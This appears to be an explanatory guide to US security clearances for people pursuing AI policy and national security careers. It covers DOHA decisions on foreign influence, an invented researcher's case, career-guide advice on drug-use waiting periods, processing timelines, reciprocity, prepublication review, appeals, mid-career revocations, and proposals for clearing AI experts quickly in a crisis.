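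Outright denials appear to be rare. DoD's central adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2 percent, according to *All posts by Ashley Jones*. That figure includes people who already had clearances, so it is not a new applicant's chance of being refused. It would also leave out applicants who withdrew or failed an agency's hiring rules.

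### Two decisions on foreign influence

Two DOHA decisions from the summer of 2026 show that applicants who raise foreign influence concerns can be either granted or denied a clearance. In June, administrative judge Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, granted a clearance to a man who had represented himself and mitigated concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. The decision came almost three years after he applied.

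Three weeks later, in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, administrative judge Harvey (2026) denied a clearance to another applicant, who had a lawyer but failed to mitigate one concern, foreign influence. The first applicant had overcome three concerns, so the number of concerns is a poor guide to the result.

Foreign ties can also combine with other problems. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01240*, Harvey (August 2026) denied a clearance after finding that the applicant had mitigated concerns about foreign preference but not those about foreign influence, financial problems or personal conduct.

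DOHA's published decisions mostly concern contractor employees whose clearances DoD had already proposed to deny or revoke and who contested the proposal. They leave out people whom DoD cleared without difficulty and people who gave up. The decisions show how judges apply SEAD 4, but the share of applicants who win is a poor guide to a typical applicant's chances.

### An invented example: an AI researcher

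Dana is an American AI researcher with a conditional offer for a DoD job that requires a Top Secret clearance. For three years, she and a professor in Beijing have written papers together on testing language models, and they exchange messages most weeks. She went to conferences in China in 2023 and 2025. She used cannabis about twice a month for two years, buying it from licensed shops in California. She stopped in October 2025, 14 months before completing her SF-86 in December 2026.

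Dana must list the professor as a foreign contact because they are still in contact and share an interest. She must report both trips and both conferences, and any later contact with foreign nationals she met there. Any meeting with Chinese officials belongs in the section on foreign governments. In the drug section, she must say when and how often she used cannabis and disclose her purchases, even though California law allowed them.

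| Fact | Possible concern | What may mitigate it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author in Beijing | Foreign influence, outside activities | Work is public and purely academic; Dana has strong ties to the United States | The professor's government or military links, and how sensitive the research is |
| Two trips to China | Foreign influence | Short professional visits, with little later contact with people she met | Whether anyone sought information from her or tried to recruit her |
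| Cannabis use | Drug involvement | 14 months without use and a signed promise to abstain | Whether the adjudicator wants a longer period after two years of regular use |

The cannabis is probably the easier problem. Dana is no longer a user, so the Bond Amendment should not bar her, and 14 months is well beyond the CIA's 90-day limit. The FBI's one-year limit could still rule her out if she applied there, because the FBI counts back from the application, not from the SF-86. If she had applied in June 2026, eight months after stopping, the FBI would have disqualified her.

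Dana's relationship with her co-author is harder to judge. The mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact might cover people she met briefly at the conferences, but it doesn't fit a three-year collaboration. For the collaboration, she would have to rely on the nature of the work, the professor's position and her own ties to the United States.

Dana should also check whether the professor's university is in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which name institutions in China, Russia and elsewhere whose involvement can endanger federal research funding. An adjudicator might see a listed university as a greater risk, though the listing would not automatically bar Dana from a clearance. If the professor also worked for a Chinese military laboratory, Dana could be refused even if she answered every question honestly.

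## Planning a career around a clearance

Nobody can begin the clearance process without a sponsor, so planning ahead mostly means keeping records, avoiding illegal drugs and having other work during a wait that may last most of a year. Career guides give the same basic advice, but some of their details are out of date, and several of their warnings are based on experience rather than official rules.

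### What the guides advise

*AI safety in national security*, a late-2026 review of this path by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that officials can influence what AI companies build because the government spends so much on defense. It also warns that entry is slow, many roles limit people's lifestyle and personal expression, and the work carries a serious risk of contributing to harm.

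*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, which US Policy Careers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more detailed advice on clearances. It draws on its writers' years in Washington and on anonymous advice from about 20 policy professionals. Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, has a guide to AI jobs in the executive branch that explains what the agencies work on, which helps with the earlier choice of employer.

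University career offices add what they have learned from students and recruiters. The table uses advice from Harvard Law School, the University of Kansas' *Intelligence Community Tips for the Hiring & Security Clearance Process* and *Intelligence National Security*, a page from Washington University in St. Louis.

| Advice | Who gives it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect addresses, jobs, travel and foreign contacts early | *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* | Official: the SF-86 asks for all of them |
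| Keep a copy of the completed SF-86 | University of Kansas | Experience, though cleared people must later update their answers |
| Stop using illegal drugs, including marijuana | All four | Official: the Bond Amendment and SEAD 4 |
| File taxes and deal with neglected debts | Harvard Law School | Official: SEAD 4 |
| Wait six months after a bankruptcy becomes final | University of Kansas | Experience or one agency's practice; SEAD 4 sets no such period |
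| Use an internship to get a first clearance | *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, WashU | Experience |
| Answer truthfully | All four | Official: false answers can be a felony |

The guides are least reliable on how long applicants must have gone without using drugs. Harvard and Kansas put the FBI's requirement at three years and WashU puts it at two, but the FBI now requires only one year without marijuana. Harvard also puts the CIA's requirement at 12 months, but the CIA has cut it to 90 days for marijuana. A student who relied on Harvard's page might wait two years longer than necessary to apply to the FBI. Applicants should rely only on the employer's current notice for these periods.

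Kansas also tells applicants to complete a form for every non-US citizen they are connected to on social media, which is much broader than the SF-86's test for foreign contacts. The Kansas page reads like a recruiter's handout, so the rule may come from a particular agency. An AI researcher with hundreds of foreign followers should ask the sponsoring agency what it requires.

WashU tells applicants to give investigators what they ask for "and nothing more". That advice is safe only for applicants who read the questions broadly. An applicant who is unsure whether a question covers a friendship or a debt should disclose it or ask the security office.

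Applying early matters most for internships. According to WashU, intelligence agencies usually open applications in the spring of the year before the internship. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* says agencies typically speed up vetting for summer interns, but doesn't say by how much. Harvard advises returning the forms as soon as possible after they arrive, but returning them quickly doesn't help if they contain mistakes.

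### Citizenship and foreign contacts

In a forum comment, US Policy Careers argued that citizenship is generally a bigger barrier than the ability to get a clearance. This is right for people who are not yet citizens, because most federal jobs require citizenship even when they don't involve classified information. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives the same warning. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen, and preparing for the SF-86 does not shorten the wait.

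Non-citizens can still work on AI policy outside the executive branch. US Policy Careers says that most congressional and policy jobs are open to people with green cards, while 80,000 Hours says that some congressional jobs are open to them but are harder to get. Many think tanks also hire non-citizens.

After someone becomes a citizen, getting a clearance can be the larger barrier. The same rules apply to naturalized and US-born citizens, but a new citizen whose parents and siblings live in China may find the foreign influence guideline much harder to satisfy than a new citizen from Canada would.

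The guides also say that people with many foreign contacts need not avoid security work. In *Can a Non-Citizen Work in a National Security Job*, Kyzer (2020) tells readers not to let foreign relatives or dual citizenship deter them, as long as they are open about these ties and prepared to wait. US Policy Careers says that foreign nationals who later become citizens can usually get a clearance, especially if their home country is an ally or at least not an adversary.

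The same ClearanceJobs article that includes Kyzer's encouragement also says that foreign influence remains a top reason for denial, and that people from less friendly countries may face significant hurdles. Harvard says dual citizenship with a country such as Iran can make approval "virtually impossible". SEAD 4 doesn't ban such dual citizens, so Harvard is describing experience rather than a rule, but the warning is still worth taking seriously.

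The number of foreign contacts is therefore a poor guide to someone's chances of getting a clearance. Thirty co-authors in Britain and Canada may matter less than one brother in the Chinese army. Someone with such co-authors has little reason to avoid security work, while someone with such a brother can still apply but should build a career that doesn't depend on getting a clearance. Past work for a foreign government also draws scrutiny, though ClearanceJobs' *Can You Get a U.S. Clearance After Working for a Foreign Government* (2025) says it does not rule out a clearance.

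### A calendar for the wait

Suppose an applicant receives a conditional offer for a Top Secret job on 1 February 2027, and the agency opens the case the same day. The published averages would give these dates:

| Date | What might happen | Figure used |
|---|---|---|
| 4–11 February 2027 | The applicant returns the SF-86 | 3 to 10 days |
| 25 February | The agency decides whether to allow an early start | 24-day average for high-risk positions |
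| 29 June | Decision, if the case is among the fastest 90 percent government-wide | 148-day average |
| 2 October | Decision for a DoD contractor | 243-day average |
| 1 November 2027 to 1 February 2028 | An intelligence agency finishes the process | 9 to 12 months |

The University of Kansas gives a longer range for intelligence jobs, 9 to 15 months from conditional offer to first day, which would put the first day as late as 1 May 2028. These dates are estimates, and many applicants will wait longer than the average. Someone with close ties abroad should plan around the later dates.

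The safest choice is usually to keep the current job until the agency has confirmed both the clearance and a start date. The job offer is conditional, and an applicant who resigns in February could be without a salary until autumn and then fail the vetting.

Someone who is unemployed or wants to move sooner could take a job that needs no clearance, such as one at a think tank. They should tell the agency about the change, since investigators may need to verify the new employer. A job advising a foreign government could raise a new concern during the investigation.

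A fellowship is another option, and 80,000 Hours calls fellowships one of the best ways into policy work. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* lists a 10-month technology fellowship in Congress and a security policy fellowship of 6 to 9 months at nongovernmental organizations in Washington. If each began on 1 March 2027, the security fellowship would end between September and December, close to the expected decision. The congressional fellowship would end around New Year, so the applicant would need to ask whether the agency would hold the job.

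Applicants should also ask whether the agency will request an interim clearance and what work it would let them do. Experts interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, said interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict the work so heavily that the person can do little of use.

### What an existing clearance is worth

Having a clearance makes it easier to get another job that requires one. Employers can often put a cleared person to work sooner, and some vacancies, such as CAISI's cyber specialist, are open only to people who already have a clearance. Orange, drawing on experience in biological and chemical defense, writes in *Landing a Cleared Job Without an Active Clearance* that a clearance makes a candidate more attractive.

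Under reciprocity, one agency should accept another's clearance decision without repeating the investigation. A 2018 directive from the Security Executive Agent gives agencies five business days to decide whether to accept an existing clearance. But experts interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI said people can wait weeks or months, even when their clearance is at or above the level the new job needs. Agencies interpret the standards differently, especially on past drug use, and contractors may have more trouble than federal employees.

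Slow clearance transfers between agencies are an old problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Reciprocity in Security Clearance Policy* quotes a House Intelligence Committee complaint that it took months to transfer the clearance of someone moving from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the CIA, even though the person would work in the same space. Kansas also warns that a prior clearance may not speed up an intelligence agency's process, since the agency may still require its own polygraph, for example.

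Contractors who leave cleared work also need a new clearance once their access has been inactive for more than 24 months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, though a recent favorable decision may speed up the process. An analyst who left cleared contract work on 1 March 2028 would have until 1 March 2030 to return without needing a new one.

Some AI organizations also look for people with clearances. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* listing describes a good candidate as someone who holds an active TS/SCI clearance or held one in the last two years. A listing for a *US/National Security Specialist* at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception, requires a prior clearance and offers $150,000 to $240,000 a year. A clearance from one summer internship would not be enough for either job, because Anthropic asks for at least ten years in national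 security roles and Apollo asks for six years of professional work, at least three of them in US intelligence or defense.

### The costs of holding one

People with clearances must report much of their private lives. Under a 2017 directive, they generally need approval before personal trips abroad, such as a vacation in Taiwan, and must report continuing close relationships with foreign nationals, including colleagues in AI research. At higher levels they must also report events such as a marriage, a new live-in partner or a foreign bank account.

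A clearance also makes publishing harder. People with access to SCI sign an agreement to submit any writing that might draw on it to the government for review before publishing, and the duty continues after they leave. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped this review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Someone who hopes to return to a think tank and write about military AI can expect delays and may have to cut material.

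The restrictions that come with a clearance affect some careers more than others. An official who drafts internal memos may hardly notice the publication rules, but they could affect an academic's articles for decades after a two-year posting.

### Denials and appeals

An applicant can lose a job offer without being formally denied a clearance. An agency may withdraw the offer because the applicant doesn't qualify under its hiring rules, the budget changes or it can't wait any longer. If the agency hasn't made a decision on the clearance, the applicant has nothing to appeal under the clearance rules. The applicant should ask the agency to say in writing whether it made a clearance decision, because future security forms ask about past investigations and any denied, suspended or revoked clearance.

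A formal denial comes with reasons and a right to respond, but the route depends on the employer:

- **DoD contractors** receive a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. They can call witnesses and question the government's. The losing side can take the case to an appeal board, which looks for errors and doesn't accept new evidence. A person who loses generally has to wait a year before trying again.
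- **Federal employees and applicants** have rights under a 1995 executive order. They can see the reasons and many of the documents, hire a lawyer at their own expense, reply in writing and appear in person. The final appeal normally goes to a panel of at least three people whom the agency head appoints, so the agency remains in control throughout.

Courts offer little further help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but could not review its reasons for the denial. Courts have since been very reluctant to judge whether an agency was right to deny a clearance, although they sometimes hear claims that the agency violated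 the Constitution.

A recent case tests that exception. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, sued the government in February 2025 on behalf of FBI employees. Four days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), a news outlet reported that the president planned to revoke Zaid's clearance, and it was revoked the next month. In December the court temporarily blocked the revocation but left agencies free to act against him through the normal process. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also plans to sue over his clearance, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

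Losing a job and losing a clearance can lead to separate disputes. In July 2026 a divided appeals court ruled that the CIA and ODNI must let intelligence officers fired over diversity-related assignments appeal their firings, though a win in that case would not restore anyone's clearance (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). In August the government asked the full court to review the ruling (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

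### A clearance lost in mid-career

Even a senior AI official can lose a clearance suddenly. On 19 August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. They included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA, who also lost his job, according to Barnes and Haberman of the *New York Times*. He had joined an NSA program at 17 and become the agency's first chief responsible AI officer.

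*Gabbard Pulls Security Clearance of 37 Intelligence Professionals* (Allen, 2025) reported that Gabbard accused the 37 of politicizing intelligence, leaking it or committing serious breaches of professional standards. But House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) noted that her memo accused the group of "some or all" of this conduct, and they asked for the evidence against each person. They also asked whether she had followed the established procedures and given people a chance to appeal. The NSA's acting director tried but failed to save Nguyen's clearance, according to WMAL's *NSA Boss Tried to Save Scientist From Clearance Purge* (2025), citing the *Times*.

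The revocation is well established, but no public evidence shows what Nguyen is supposed to have done. He later became senior fellow for AI at a think tank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Vinh Nguyen* page. His career suggests that expertise and contacts outside government are good protection for a career if a clearance is lost, though few people have his seniority. A junior analyst whose experience is all classified would have much less to show a new employer.

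### Clearing AI experts faster in a crisis

The Institute for Law & AI worries that in an AI emergency, such as the theft of a powerful model, the government would need outside experts within days and could not clear them in time. It proposes several changes:

- Create a reserve corps of experts whom the government has already cleared and can call up for short periods.
- Set up a fast track that puts AI security experts at the front of the queue during emergencies, and pay for more investigators.
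- Run suitability reviews and clearance decisions at the same time, accept other agencies' clearances, and make interim clearances more useful.
- Look back over a shorter period of past drug use for highly qualified experts, or grant more waivers where the need clearly outweighs the risk.

The last proposal has a legal limit because agencies cannot waive the Bond Amendment for current drug users. It would also hold scarce experts to a lower standard than other applicants, even though their skills do not make them less vulnerable to pressure. Adjudicators would have the least time to resolve doubts about an applicant during an emergency.

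Rushed investigations have caused trouble before. The Justice Department accused USIS, once the government's largest private provider of background checks, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without completing the required quality reviews. USIS was paid per case, so it had an incentive to finish quickly. A fast track for AI experts could create similar pressure, and the experts might have foreign co-authors and investments that take time to examine. Many would also keep their jobs at AI companies, which the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges could divide their loyalties.

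The reserve corps would avoid much of this problem because investigators would do the full check before the emergency. At the 2023 price of $5,410 each, standard Top Secret investigations for 500 reservists would cost about $2.7 million. Agencies would still have to keep vetting the reservists, who would have to accept limits on travel and publishing even though the crisis might never come.
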